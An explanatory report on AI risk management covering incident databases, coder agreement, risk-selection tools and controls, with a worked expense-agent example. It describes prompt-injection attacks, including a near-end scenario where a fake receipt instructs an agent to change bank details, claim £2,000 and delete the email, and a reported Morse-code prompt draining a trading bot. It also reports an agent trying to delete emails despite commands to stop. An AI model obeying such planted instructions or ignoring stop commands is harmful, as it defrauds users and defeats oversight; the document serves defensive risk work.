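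The claim about the examples is stronger in the software than in the notice, which offers them only as illustrations. IBM's *Class*, the technical definition of an incident record, describes an incident as an event that is "a realised or materialised risk". The link from the record to a risk likewise means that the incident is a materialisation of that risk. The format therefore assumes the first two of the four premises.

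Many of the examples don't meet this definition. IBM's tutorial for the software, run in November 2025, found 38 incident records and printed three in full. Only one of the three describes an event, the hostile replies from Bing's chatbot. Another reports research on whether language models could help someone plan a biological attack, and the third makes a general point about biased healthcare data. A program that counted incidents for "dangerous use" would count the biological attack research as an occurrence, although the record describes only test scenarios.

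IBM left the fields for status, severity, likelihood, impact and consequence empty in all three printed records. The missing status is the most surprising, given IBM's notice that events may be evolving or resolved. Leaving likelihood blank is more defensible, because it's hard to interpret the likelihood of something that has already happened.

IBM also provides no separate field for the date of the event, the organisation involved, the AI system or any action taken afterwards. There are dates for when the record was created and changed, and in the printed examples the author field contains the news outlet and the month of publication. A record can link to a control that detects the incident, but this doesn't show what the organisation did about it. It can also link to one variant, meaning an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same systems. If lawyers repeatedly make the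 same mistake, a record of one case therefore can't link to all the others.

The theft of tokens belonging to Drift, the chat agent from the previous section, is a plausible first example for unauthorized use. IBM's format could link it to both unauthorized use and attacks on external resources, since an incident may refer to several risks. But the month of the thefts, the names of Salesloft and Drift, and the cancellation of the tokens would have to go in the free-text description. Although a person could read them there, a company that wanted its software to list every theft from a chat agent since August 2025, and what stopped each one, would need to add fields for these details itself.

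## Incident databases and how incidents are classified

Public incident databases record many of the details missing from IBM's format and cover far more events, though most of their material also comes from the news.

### The main collections

| Collection | Size in 2026 | Source of entries | What qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database (AIID) | Incident numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July | Articles and other documents that anyone may submit and human editors review | An alleged harm or near harm that implicates an AI system |
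| AIAAIC repository | More than 2,200 incidents by October | Media coverage | Incidents and controversies over AI, algorithms or automation |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards around the middle of the year | Clusters of news articles that language models filter | Events that led to certain harms, or plausibly could |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | 1,600 incidents | The AIID | Whatever the AIID accepts |

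*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) compares the AIID with the OECD's monitor. Although anyone can submit a report to the AIID, 123 named contributors supplied 84% of its submissions, mostly by sending in articles they happened to read. Several reports can cover one incident, and *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) gives a total of 6,173 reports for May. McGregor, who directs the organisation behind the database, explains that it uses "incident" because "accident" would have left out intended harms and "hazard" doesn't describe an event.

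AIAAIC stands for "AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies". Golpayegani and colleagues describe a related taxonomy that divides harms into nine types and 69 subtypes. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) reports that AIAAIC's records also have fields for the developer, the deployer, the consequences and any response.

The MIT tracker takes its incidents from the AIID. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* explains that a company called Arcola AI uses a language model to classify the AIID's reports. Anyone who cites the AIID and the tracker as separate sources is therefore citing the same events twice.

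### From a news report to a classified incident

Suppose a newspaper reports that a clothes shop refused a refund its chatbot had promised for a coat. An editor at the AI Incident Database (AIID) checks whether the database already covers the event, then files the article under the existing incident number or gives the event a new one. The OECD's monitor groups articles automatically within a rolling four-day window, so it could record a column about the same refund a week later as a second incident.

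Duplicate entries and general articles about a trend can inflate incident counts considerably. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's incident monitor for US cases in 2025 that linked chatbots to self-harm and found 77 matching entries. Only three individual cases remained after they removed the duplicates and general articles.

The editor also decides whether the event counts as an incident. Under the AI Incident Database editing rules, a report of a qualifying event is an "incident", while a report of a hazard or concern with no such event is an "issue". The coat story would probably be an incident because the customer says she lost money. An article warning that shop chatbots tend to invent policies would be an issue. The OECD's monitor uses language models to sort events into incidents, hazards and unrelated material.

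An incident can be included in the AIID on the basis of an allegation alone. In a note to *Exploration of Entity Identification and Graph-based Relationship Curation* (Muzaffar, Thirumal Reddy and Bazargun, 2025), the database's editors warn that they usually have no independent evidence of what happened and that press reports can be wrong. They identify the developer, deployer and alleged victims by hand. They date the incident by the event itself if they can, and otherwise by the earliest harm.

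The MIT tracker classifies incidents in the AIID by risk category and severity. Mylius built the tool for this and describes it in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025). The tool calls a language model twice. In the first call, the model summarises the reports, lists the harms and assigns MIT's domain, subdomain and causal codes.

In the second call, the model rates the severity of each kind of harm, such as physical harm or financial loss. It receives only a structured list of the harms, because commentary in the articles had led to errors. The severity scale comes from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* and runs from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). One lost refund should score very low for financial loss and nothing for physical harm. The tool also assigns a risk level under the EU's AI Act.

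Mylius's tool indicates confidence by rating whether the reports contain enough information for a reliable classification. It also stores a short reason for each decision, which helps people trace mistakes. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) uses agreement between models instead. Three models independently assigned each of the incidents behind OWASP's 2026 ranking, including 342 from AIAAIC, to one of 20 categories or "out of scope", and the researchers marked the cases where all three chose the same category. Disagreement is a good reason for a person to look at an incident, but agreement is weaker evidence that the label is right, since models can make the same mistakes.

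People decide which events enter the AIID, and a model then assigns the tracker's risk categories, so a model's error puts an incident in the wrong category. In the OECD's monitor, models also filter events, so an error can wrongly include an incident or leave one out.

### How often coders agree

The simplest measure of reliability is how often two coders give the same answer, but this can be misleading when a category is rare. In the invented example below, two coders read 100 incidents and decide whether each one belongs in a rare category and whether it belongs in a common one.

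| | Rare category | Common category |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 2 | 47 |
| Only the first coder says yes | 3 | 3 |
| Only the second coder says yes | 3 | 3 |
| Both say no | 92 | 47 |
| Agreement | 94% | 94% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 90.5% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.37 | 0.88 |

For the rare category, each coder says yes to five incidents, but they agree on only two of them. Most of the 94% comes from the many incidents that obviously don't belong. Two people who each said yes to a random 5% of incidents would still agree 90.5% of the time (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that was possible:

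κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. In a case reported by Popchanovska and colleagues, two annotators judged whether a company had responded with protections against conflicts of interest in each of 300 records. They agreed on 97% of the records, yet kappa was only 0.17. Both applied the label to the same single record, and one of them also applied it to nine others. Kappa is unstable with so few positive cases, but the 97% alone would have hidden how rarely the annotators agreed on when the label applied.

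Several studies have used kappa to measure agreement between people and models on incident data. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) had two experts classify 10 AIID incidents separately and then reach a consensus, which it compared with eight models' answers. Mengesha and colleagues gave a model and three or four people sets of incidents and asked whether each incident matched a precisely defined type of harm. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), two researchers and a model identified which of 171 work tasks each incident involved. Popchanovska and colleagues compared a model's labels for types of response with those of their two annotators.

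| Study | What the coders judged | Kappa between people | Kappa between model and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | Severity of harm | 0.31 | Several models at or above 0.31 |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | Risk level under the AI Act | 0.56 | Below zero for four of eight models; at least 0.56 for the best model after new instructions |
| Mengesha and colleagues | Injuries involving self-driving vehicles | 0.56 | 0.69 |
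| Mengesha and colleagues | Harm involving chatbots | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* | Work tasks involved | 0.89 | 0.76; 0.97 after new instructions |
| Popchanovska and colleagues | Types of response | 0.76 | 0.84 and 0.88 |

The MIT figures use a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses on an ordered scale.

Models mostly agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, as the MIT AI Risk Initiative now tells users of its tracker. That is a low standard for severity, where agreement between two experts is only 0.31, so small differences in average severity between categories mean very little. Mylius's earlier spot checks suggested that the model's severity rating differed from a person's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents, which is a lot on a five-point scale.

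The comparison in MIT's pilot also favours the models, because MIT scored the experts against each other but the models against the experts' consensus, from which discussion had probably removed some individual mistakes. The highest model scores, including the 0.97 in the workplace study and MIT's improved result for the AI Act, come from instructions that researchers had revised using the same incidents they then tested on. MIT plans to hold back some incidents for future tests, which should give a more realistic figure.

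A model can also score well overall but poorly on one part of the task. Mengesha and colleagues' model did well at deciding whether a self-driving incident matched their question, but its agreement with people on whether the specified harm had occurred was lower (a kappa of 0.51, compared with 0.80 between people). Classifications can also vary between runs of the same model. When MIT ran each model three times on the same incidents, Claude Opus 4.6 gave consistent classifications 94% of the time and the cheaper Haiku 4.5 only 69%.

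These results justify using a model to sort thousands of reports so that people can find the relevant ones. But a company should have someone read the incident report before basing a decision on its severity score.

### Why counts are not rates

The AIID had just over 750 incidents when *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) described it, and it has since more than doubled. Mengesha and colleagues point out that an incident count depends on how often people report harms, how much they use AI, and how often each use causes harm. The growth therefore doesn't show that AI has become twice as dangerous.

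An incident reaches a database only if somebody notices the harm, recognises the role of AI, records it and reports it. The database must then find the report and accept it. If half of all cases were lost at each of these six steps, fewer than 2% would be included. The real loss rates are unknown and vary by type of harm. A shocking chatbot reply to an American customer is much more likely to be included than a credit model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English.

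Media attention affects which kinds of incidents are reported as well as how many. The MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that systems for generating images, voice or video now account for around half of reported incidents. These incidents may be that common, but a fake video of a politician, for example, is also easy to notice and newsworthy.

Language and editors' interests also affect which incidents a database records. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes how reports of AI-generated election videos in Kosovo led him to search local coverage and work backwards. At least 15 of the 148 incidents that the AIID added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as measures of frequency, but they do show how much a database can miss until somebody reads the local press.

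Security events are especially hard to count because attackers don't announce most of what they do, failed attacks rarely become public, and companies may deal with an intrusion privately. Mengesha and colleagues tried to track AI-enabled data breaches at large financial firms. They found one match in the AIID for the year to October 2024 and two for the following year. In Verizon's annual reports, breaches at such firms fell from 117 to 50, but this probably reflected changes in who contributed data, and the reports didn't identify which breaches involved AI. The researchers concluded that they couldn't classify the trend. Unauthorized use in IBM's sense is hard to count for the same reasons, so a lack of public cases is poor evidence that stolen agent credentials are rare.

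The amount of use is often the largest unknown in interpreting incident counts. Self-driving cars are an exception, because US companies must report certain crashes and the industry publishes estimates of miles driven. Mengesha and colleagues found that reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while miles driven rose from about 57 million to 187 million. Crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. Someone with only the counts would have concluded that the cars were getting more dangerous.

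Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the AIID more directly in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision, so the researchers compared those reports with the AIID's self-driving incidents from January 2019 to February 2025. The monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12. The researchers also used each series to assign every month to one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two phase assignments matched in 15.3% of months, against 9.7% expected by chance (kappa = 0.06).

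Some of the mismatch probably comes from scope, since the AIID's series includes crashes outside California and the state's reports include minor collisions. But journalists follow this technology closely, and the AIID's counts still indicated almost nothing about the number of collisions. The counts are unlikely to be more informative for an agent that runs inside a company.

New reporting laws may not help the public databases much. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, but Mengesha and colleagues note that it doesn't require authorities to publish them. California's law on the most capable models doesn't require public disclosure either.

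Defenders of incident counts can reply that the counts still help people spot new kinds of failure, which doesn't require a denominator. The AI Incident Database's roundup for February to April (2026) reports a pronounced cluster of incidents involving agents, and Atherton's next roundup lists 11 under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. In one, someone on X reportedly used a Morse code prompt to make a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok transfer $200,000 in tokens. This could fit IBM's category of unauthorized use. In another, an agent reportedly tried to delete a Meta research director's emails despite her commands to stop, which is closer to IBM's misaligned actions.

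This reply is partly convincing. After reading about the Morse code case, a company with a payment agent can reasonably start testing it with encoded instructions. But the company can't tell from the 11 incidents whether to spend more on this risk than on the risk of invented refund policies. A sudden cluster of incidents may also reflect what an editor was looking for that month, as it did with Kosovo.

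### What organisations did afterwards

Incident databases can also show how companies and others respond when something goes wrong. A study by Popchanovska and colleagues, first published in March 2026, tries to classify these responses across 9,705 entries: 1,200 from the AIID, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 7,027 from the OECD's monitor. The researchers used one news article for each entry, usually the first that the database links to. They did not remove duplicates when an event appeared in more than one database.

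The researchers had a language model, GPT-5-mini, extract every action that an article said was taken after the incident. It found actions in 6,902 entries, but a formatting fault lost nine of them. The model then drafted categories from batches of the extracted actions. The researchers compared these drafts by hand with MIT's existing taxonomy of mitigations, which has 23 subcategories, and added nine subcategories for responses that didn't fit. Finally, the model gave each of the remaining 6,893 entries up to five labels from the resulting list of 32.

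Investigating the incident was the most common response in all three databases, with 2,250 entries, or about a third. Reporting or disclosing the incident came second, with 2,163. By broad category, operational measures such as investigation, monitoring and recovery accounted for 30% to 35% of the labels in each database, and transparency and accountability measures accounted for 26% to 30%.

The nine added subcategories consist of two that fit within MIT's existing categories and seven that form four new ones.

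| Added response | Examples | Share of classified entries, by database |
|---|---|---|
| Incident investigation | Finding the cause of a specific failure | 30–43% |
| Training and support | Retraining staff, helping victims | 11–17% |
| Corrective and restrictive actions | Switching off a feature, pausing a service in one country | 20–25% |
| Legal, regulatory and enforcement actions | Lawsuits, prosecutions, regulators' orders | 34–45% |
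| Financial, economic and market controls | Compensation, removal from an app store | 13–16% |
| Avoidance and denial | Rejecting responsibility, refusing to act | 3–4% |

The coat case closely resembles a real incident involving Air Canada's chatbot. The chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling, contrary to the airline's policy. The airline said it would update the chatbot but refused the refund, arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. A list of measures a company can plan for itself would include the update, but not the tribunal's order or the airline's attempt to avoid responsibility.

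In each database, 77% to 80% of the classified entries include at least one added subcategory, but these figures overstate the gap in MIT's taxonomy. As Popchanovska and colleagues acknowledge, MIT's list already covered emergency shutdowns under incident response, and investigations overlap with its entries on testing and recovery. The clearly new additions are denial and actions by courts, regulators and markets. Denial isn't a mitigation, since it doesn't reduce harm and may delay a remedy, so MIT had good reason to leave it out, though it still belongs in a description of what companies do.

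The frequencies describe what newspapers report. Lawsuits and fines are public, while a company may retrain a model or change its monitoring without telling anyone. The study therefore probably overstates legal responses and understates technical ones. It also probably understates avoidance, because newspapers rarely report that a company said nothing.

Individual labels can be wrong too. Another model checked 375 extracted actions from 100 articles and judged 86.7% of them faithful to the source. Most of the rest had lost a qualification, such as "allegedly", or the name of whoever made the claim. GPT-5-mini and the two human annotators assigned labels using only the subcategories' names, without the researchers' definitions, so their high agreement shows only that they read the names similarly. In one entry, the model recorded a restriction after ChatGPT falsely described a Norwegian man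 as a murderer, but the restriction was Apple's suspension of a different product.

Popchanovska and colleagues do not claim that any of the responses worked. They labelled announced plans the same way as completed actions, and they didn't check whether similar incidents happened again. A company can use their list to prepare for what may follow an incident, such as a regulator's order or a claim for compensation. It can't conclude from the list that investigation, the most common response, is also the most effective. The researchers suggest linking each response to later outcomes, such as how long the harm lasted and whether it recurred, which would require evidence from well after the first news story.

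## From a planned use to its risks and mitigations

Companies usually start with something they want AI to do. They then have to work out which entries in a risk taxonomy apply to it, what to do about each one, and who should do it. The tools and frameworks for this differ in detail, but the work has roughly five steps:

1. Describe the planned use.
2. Select the risks that apply to it.
3. Attach mitigations to each selected risk, or record a decision to accept it.
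4. Assign each mitigation to someone who can carry it out and check it.
5. Monitor the system in use, and go back to an earlier step when something changes.

A clothes shop might want an agent to handle expenses for its 300 employees. The agent would search employees' email for receipts and file claims in the finance system, which pays the employees back. The shop needs to turn a general list of AI risks into a short list of actions that particular people will take to manage this agent's risks.

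### Describing the use

Piorkowski and colleagues separate six parts of an AI system, each of which can bring its own risks.

| Part | What it means | For the expense agent |
|---|---|---|
| Use case | A broad domain, often one that regulations name | Staff administration |
| Use | The specific problem to solve | Turning emailed receipts into claims |
| Context | Who uses the system and its output, and where | Staff file claims, finance pays them, and anyone can email the staff |
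| Data | What the model learned from, including any fine-tuning data | Mostly unknown, because a supplier trained the model |
| Model | The foundation model | A general-purpose model from the supplier |
| Prompt | The instructions and other input the model receives | The shop's instructions plus the text of emails |

Describing the parts separately lets a company reuse some of its work. If the refund chatbot runs on the same model, the shop can reuse that model's hallucination tests and reassess only the use, the context and the prompt.

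The description of the planned use also limits which risks people can identify later. For example, "an expenses assistant for staff" is accurate but omits that strangers can email text to the model. That access matters more for unauthorized use than the choice of model does.

### Selecting risks with questionnaires

Piorkowski and colleagues built a small questionnaire from five entries in the IBM atlas: hallucination, toxic output, prompt injection, restrictions on how a company may use a model, and personal information in data. They asked five AI risk researchers, one of whom co-wrote the paper, under what conditions each risk should come up. The panel produced 14 conditions. One was that people who supply input may include instructions that make the model generate falsehoods. This condition became two questions, about whether the input will include content from people and whether the project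 will use generative AI. If both answers are yes, hallucination is listed as a "potential" risk, and a reviewer later decides whether it is relevant.

There are three questionnaires because no one person in a company knows everything about a system. The project owner, who may have no technical background, answers the questions about the use. A data scientist uses the supplier's documents and public benchmarks to answer the questions about the model. The company can complete the last questionnaire, on whether the supplier's terms allow the planned use, only after it has settled the use and the model.

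Suppliers often don't document whether they screened the training data for toxic content. Piorkowski and colleagues would flag the risk in that case, although they say the decision depends on the company's tolerance for risk. Flagging it is safer, but suppliers disclose so little that the same few training-data risks would appear on almost every project's list.

A questionnaire makes the selection easy to check, since a reviewer can trace each risk to an answer, but it takes a lot of work to build. At nearly three conditions per risk, the atlas's 95 entries would need about 270 conditions. The conditions also need careful wording. In the paper's example, a question-answering agent in a tourist visitor centre has a potential prompt injection risk because possibly malicious people interact with it and can see its output. Someone who emails hidden instructions to the shop's staff may never see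 what the expense agent does with them, so if the shop copied the visitor centre's conditions word for word, it could wrongly rule out one of the easiest ways to attack its agent.

The paper presents this questionnaire as an illustration and reports no trial with company teams, so there are no figures for how many relevant risks it finds.

### Selecting risks with a language model

AI Atlas Nexus, which IBM formerly called Risk Atlas Nexus, needs only a written description of the planned use. As Vejsbjerg and colleagues describe it, the user picks one of nine taxonomies or adds her own, and a language model selects risks from it for her to review. She can then look up any controls linked to the risks she keeps.

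The software's settings can change the result considerably. IBM's tutorial *Risk identification* includes an option to cap the number of risks, and two of its examples set the cap at five out of the whole atlas. Users can also supply worked examples for the model to imitate. The tutorial's own example is a medical chatbot that assesses patients' symptoms. It lists 12 risks, four of them about transparency, but omits hallucination and the exposure of personal information. Vejsbjerg and colleagues' results for a very similar chatbot include data privacy and "confabulation", NIST's term for hallucination. A medical chatbot that makes things up could hurt someone, so the tutorial's list is a bad one to imitate. A model that learned from it might leave hallucination out of other lists as well.

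Vejsbjerg and colleagues report more than 5,700 visits to the demonstration and positive informal feedback. That is some evidence of interest, but it doesn't show whether the software picks the right risks.

*GAF-Guard* (Tirupathi, Salwala and colleagues, 2025) extends the same software to cover the later steps. One AI agent fills in a questionnaire from the user's description, and another selects risks from the answers. The user can correct either result. Once the system is running, other agents watch for the selected risks and for "drift", meaning prompts that stray from the planned use. An incident agent notifies people when it finds a problem.

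They tested the drift monitor on invented prompts about software development. The model was 86% accurate when it scored each prompt's relevance against written criteria, 83% when given examples written for that particular use, and 66% when given fixed examples. With no examples at all, it judged every prompt relevant, so it could not detect drift.

The whole workflow was tested on ten recorded runs for a system that handles customer complaints. A language model compared each run with an answer the researchers had prepared by hand, and the average score was 0.96. On a stricter measure of reliability, which requires success on every repeated attempt, the score fell from 0.92 for one attempt to 0.87 for three. These scores combine risk selection with human review, risk detection and drift monitoring, so they don't show how many risks the system missed. The test was also very small and covered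 only one use.

Selecting the risks of a planned use is hard to test because people disagree about which risks are relevant. Tirupathi and colleagues compare three industry reports on generative AI in software development. All three include intellectual property, security threats and data leaks, but only one includes hallucination and only one includes environmental impact.

### How LITMUS checks a risk against published evidence

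*LITMUS* (Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues, 2026) describes the most thorough test so far of whether a risk is relevant to a planned use. The system combines a use and a risk into a claim, such as "unfair discrimination is a risk in a voice-command system for cars". It splits the claim into smaller ones about parts of the use, searches the web for evidence on each, and estimates whether the evidence supports it. If more than half of the smaller claims have support, the system counts the risk as relevant, and it gives the reviewer the sources along with the verdict.

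To test it, the researchers needed pairs of uses and risks for which they already knew whether the risk applied. They took 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database and had a language model rewrite each as a plan for a system that had not yet gone wrong. The risk that had materialised was the correct answer. No database records risks that don't apply, so they had ChatGPT invent 120 pairs in which the risk was irrelevant, five for each of MIT's 24 subdomains. They also ran GPT-OSS-120B, a general language model, on the same pairs without the search. Each system received every pair twice, once worded as "this is a risk" and once as "this is not a risk".

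| System and wording | Missed risks, out of 200 | Superfluous risks, out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| LITMUS, "is a risk" | 4 | 33 |
| LITMUS, "is not a risk" | 23 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, "is a risk" | 1 | 32 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, "is not a risk" | 0 | 55 |

With the natural wording, LITMUS was no better than the plain language model. The paper emphasises that LITMUS is not sensitive to wording, and its F1 score, which combines missed and superfluous risks into one figure, is indeed 0.91 both times. But the stable score hides a large change, because with the negative wording LITMUS missed almost six times as many risks and wrongly flagged a third as many. A system that flagged every risk for every use would score 0.77 on this test, so 0.91 is also less impressive than it sounds. (The paper gives LITMUS an accuracy of 94% with the negative wording, but its own counts work out to 89%.)

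LITMUS has a clearer advantage in its sources. It links to pages it found through a search, so a reviewer can read them to see why a risk is on the list. When the researchers checked 75 citations from GPT-OSS-120B, only a third had the title of a real paper and fewer than a fifth were fully correct.

Real pages can still be weak evidence. For a system that optimises a fleet of vehicles, LITMUS gave a probability of 0.98 to a claim that toxic content is a risk, because training data from public websites often contains some. That is true of most language models and of little use to a fleet manager. For a model that predicts house prices, LITMUS made the opposite mistake and ruled out a lack of capability after finding papers about accurate price models. Those papers are weak evidence that this model will be accurate, and in the original incident, Zillow ended its home-buying business after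 inaccurate predictions.

Three experts also checked a sample of 50 results. LITMUS agreed with the majority in 98% of cases on whether the smaller claim fitted the planned use, 81% on whether the evidence was relevant, and 86% on whether it supported the claim. The experts agreed with each other only 67% of the time on relevance and 62% on support, so the majority view is a weak standard.

The test probably favours LITMUS, because it uses risks that have already led to public incidents, which people tend to write about. Tirupathi and colleagues acknowledge that the system does worse on new risks, such as the interaction of several AI agents. LITMUS treats a lack of evidence the same way as evidence against a risk, so for a new kind of agent, a reviewer should read "not supported" as "nobody has written about this yet".

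### What missed and superfluous risks cost

Suppose the shop checks all 95 entries in the IBM atlas for its expense agent, and 15 of them apply. If LITMUS made errors at the same rates as it did with the natural wording, it would on average miss about 0.3 of the 15 and wrongly flag about 22 of the other 80. Ruling those 22 out at 20 minutes each would take someone about seven hours. The number of wrong flags could well be higher, because LITMUS was tested on pairs that ChatGPT invented to be obviously unrelated, and many of the atlas's entries come closer to applying.

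Seven hours is annoying but manageable. A missed risk can do far more harm, because every later step starts from the selected list, so nobody mitigates the risk or watches for it. The completed assessment may even reassure people. A reviewer can also spot a superfluous risk and delete it, but can find a missing one only by reading the full taxonomy.

This is a good reason to prefer tools that select too much, as long as someone then shortens the list. If nobody does, the important risks get lost among the others, and the shop may add controls that only slow its staff down. A cap of five risks seems unwise for anything more dangerous than a demonstration. It would also be sensible for someone to read the whole taxonomy for one project every few months to see what the software left out.

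### Guardrails, detectors, actions and controls

A company next decides whether to act on each risk it has selected. Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues (2026), in *Granite.Trust Policy Tools*, point out that it can accept some risks and just document them. The rest need mitigations, and the available catalogues list quite different things as mitigations.

General guardrails apply to a whole system. They include the supplier's safety training of the model and filters on its inputs and outputs. IBM's 2024 white paper recommends such guardrails without tying most of them to particular risks. Baracaldo and colleagues call a supplier's built-in protections a good first line of defence. But the supplier chose the principles behind these protections, often describes those principles vaguely, and can't know each customer's needs. A built-in guardrail may block a harmless question but not cover what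 a shop's chatbot should say about a competitor. Fine-tuning a model can also weaken its safety training.

Their alternative is a policy file that lawyers can read and software can apply. For each risk, the company states what a reply must not contain, what it may contain and how to decline a request. It also names an "exception", which the software raises when a reply breaks the policy so that another part of the system can respond. The shop could use such a file to keep bank details out of the expense agent's replies. The format governs the content of replies, while ordinary access rules control whether the agent may open a particular mailbox.

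IBM's Granite Guardian is a family of models that read a prompt or a reply and answer yes or no to whether a risk is present. According to *Granite Guardian* (2024), they cover harmful content such as violence and social bias, attempts to get past a model's safeguards, and replies that a supplied document doesn't support. Users can set the probability at which the detector flags a risk. They can also define other risks, but they have to test those definitions. The developers trained and tested the models in English, and warn that attacks on the detector can produce unexpected results.

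Setting the alarm threshold is harder when attacks are rare. Suppose the expense agent reads 20,000 emails a month, ten of which contain hidden instructions. A detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest would raise nine correct alarms and about 100 false ones. Staff could check 109 emails a month, but they might stop looking carefully after the first few dozen. A detector also needs an input to analyse, so it can't help with a risk such as missing documentation.

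Recommended actions tell an organisation what to do but let it decide who does it and how to show it was done. The best-known collection is NIST's generative AI profile, published in July 2024, which covers 12 risks. Its actions are organised by the four functions of NIST's wider framework (govern, map, measure and manage), and each has an identifier and a list of the risks it addresses. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) extracted 203 measures from the profile, more than from any of the other 12 documents it studied.

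Controls are even more specific. In *The Unified Control Framework*, Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman (2025), who work for the governance software company Credo AI, set out 42 controls for 50 risk scenarios. The first control covers access to AI systems. It lists five actions, including defining who may do what, setting up authentication and logging access. It also lists the evidence to keep, such as configuration files and records of reviews, and the people involved, such as security administrators and compliance officers. Each company then turns the control into concrete tasks for its own system, which makes the control auditable.

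Credo AI has since built a larger catalogue. *AI Governance Intelligence, Unified and Free* (Eisenberg and Sanders, 2026) introduced it in March 2026 with 80 risk scenarios and more than 100 controls, and Credo AI's *AI Governance Insights Hub* puts the number of controls at 116. Users can vote on whether a control works in practice. These votes may help a company choose between similar controls, but they are opinions, and people who have installed a control may be biased in its favour.

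| Catalogue | Size | What a record contains | Link to risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's 2024 white paper | A short list | A general guardrail | Mostly none |
| Granite Guardian | Several built-in risks, plus custom ones | A definition that produces a yes or no | One definition for each risk |
| NIST generative AI profile | 203 measures | A suggested action with an identifier | Each action names its risks |
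| Unified Control Framework | 42 controls, 50 risk scenarios | A control with guidance, tasks and evidence | Each control names its risks |
| Credo AI's newer catalogue | 116 controls, 80 risk scenarios, 166 regulations and standards | A control in a browsable network | Each control links to risks and regulations |
| MIT's mitigation database | 831 measures | A name, a description and a category | None of its own |

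Adding these totals would count some measures twice, because the MIT database, which Saeri and colleagues built, includes the 203 measures from NIST and the 42 from the Unified Control Framework.

### Sorting measures by what they do

Saeri and colleagues collected their 831 measures from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025. They considered grouping the measures by the risk each one addresses, the stage of a system's life, the people responsible, or whether the measure changes the technology or human behaviour. Grouping them by both life stage and what each one changes fitted the most measures, and gave four categories and 23 subcategories.

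| Category | Share of measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and oversight | 30% | Risk committees, protection for whistleblowers |
| Technical and security | 12% | Protecting a model from theft, filtering its output |
| Operational process | 36% | Testing, access management, incident response |
| Transparency and accountability | 21% | Documentation, incident reports, ways for users to complain |

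The last 2% didn't fit anywhere. They include "safety culture" and "avoiding hype", which are hard to turn into a task for a particular person.

The shares depend heavily on which documents the team chose. Two of the 13, from NIST and a UK government department, supply 45% of the measures, so the low share of technical measures doesn't show that companies neglect them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the taxonomy also leaves out cost and effectiveness.

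A taxonomy of measures helps a company see what it could do, or whether all its measures are of the same type, but is less useful to someone who has just selected a risk and wants measures for it. Seven of the 13 documents explicitly link measures to risks, and four don't link them at all. Saeri and colleagues call a full mapping a critical next step. MIT's datasets on risks, incidents and mitigations were also separate until *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) presented a tool for exploring them together.

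Eisenberg and colleagues started with at least one control for each risk, and more than 100 in all. They found so much overlap that they merged the controls into about 40. Each merged control covered an average of 4.1 risks, which works out at more than three controls for the average risk. Testing a system with simulated attacks covered eight risks, the most of any control.

The expense agent illustrates why this happens.

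| Measure | Unauthorized use | The agent enters a wrong amount | The agent shows one employee another's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run with the employee's own permissions | Limits what an attacker can reach | Limits whose claims it can get wrong | Prevents most cases |
| Compare each claim with its receipt | Catches clumsy fraud | Catches most cases | No effect |
| Have a person approve each claim | Can stop a false claim | Can stop a wrong claim | No effect |
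| Scan emails for hidden instructions | Catches some attacks | No effect | Helps only if an email caused it |
| Keep a log of actions | Helps trace the attack | Helps find the error | Shows who saw what |

A measure can affect several risks because it usually changes a part of the system that they all involve, such as its permissions. A risk usually has several causes, and no measure in the table deals with every way an attacker could take over the agent. Combining measures helps most when they fail for different reasons. If a person and a detector each catch 80% of false claims, together they would catch 96% only if their mistakes were unrelated, but a well-forged receipt could fool both.

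The links in a catalogue are therefore only suggestions. Eisenberg and colleagues assume that each control reduces its linked risks by more than a negligible amount, but they don't estimate how much. They based the links largely on existing frameworks, their own expertise and interviews with colleagues.

### Protecting the expense agent from unauthorized use

Suppose the shop has selected the risk of unauthorized use, in which an attacker takes control of an agent or something it holds. The attacker has to gain some control and then use it, and the damage depends on what the agent can do and what information it has. A mitigation can address any of these conditions.

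The easiest way to build the agent would be to give it one account that can read all 300 mailboxes and file claims for anyone. The account might also be able to send email and update bank details, in case those turned out to be useful. An attacker could then send an employee called Priya a fake hotel receipt with hidden instructions for the agent to change her bank details, claim £2,000 and delete the email. Anyone who stole the account's access token could copy all 300 mailboxes without sending an email.

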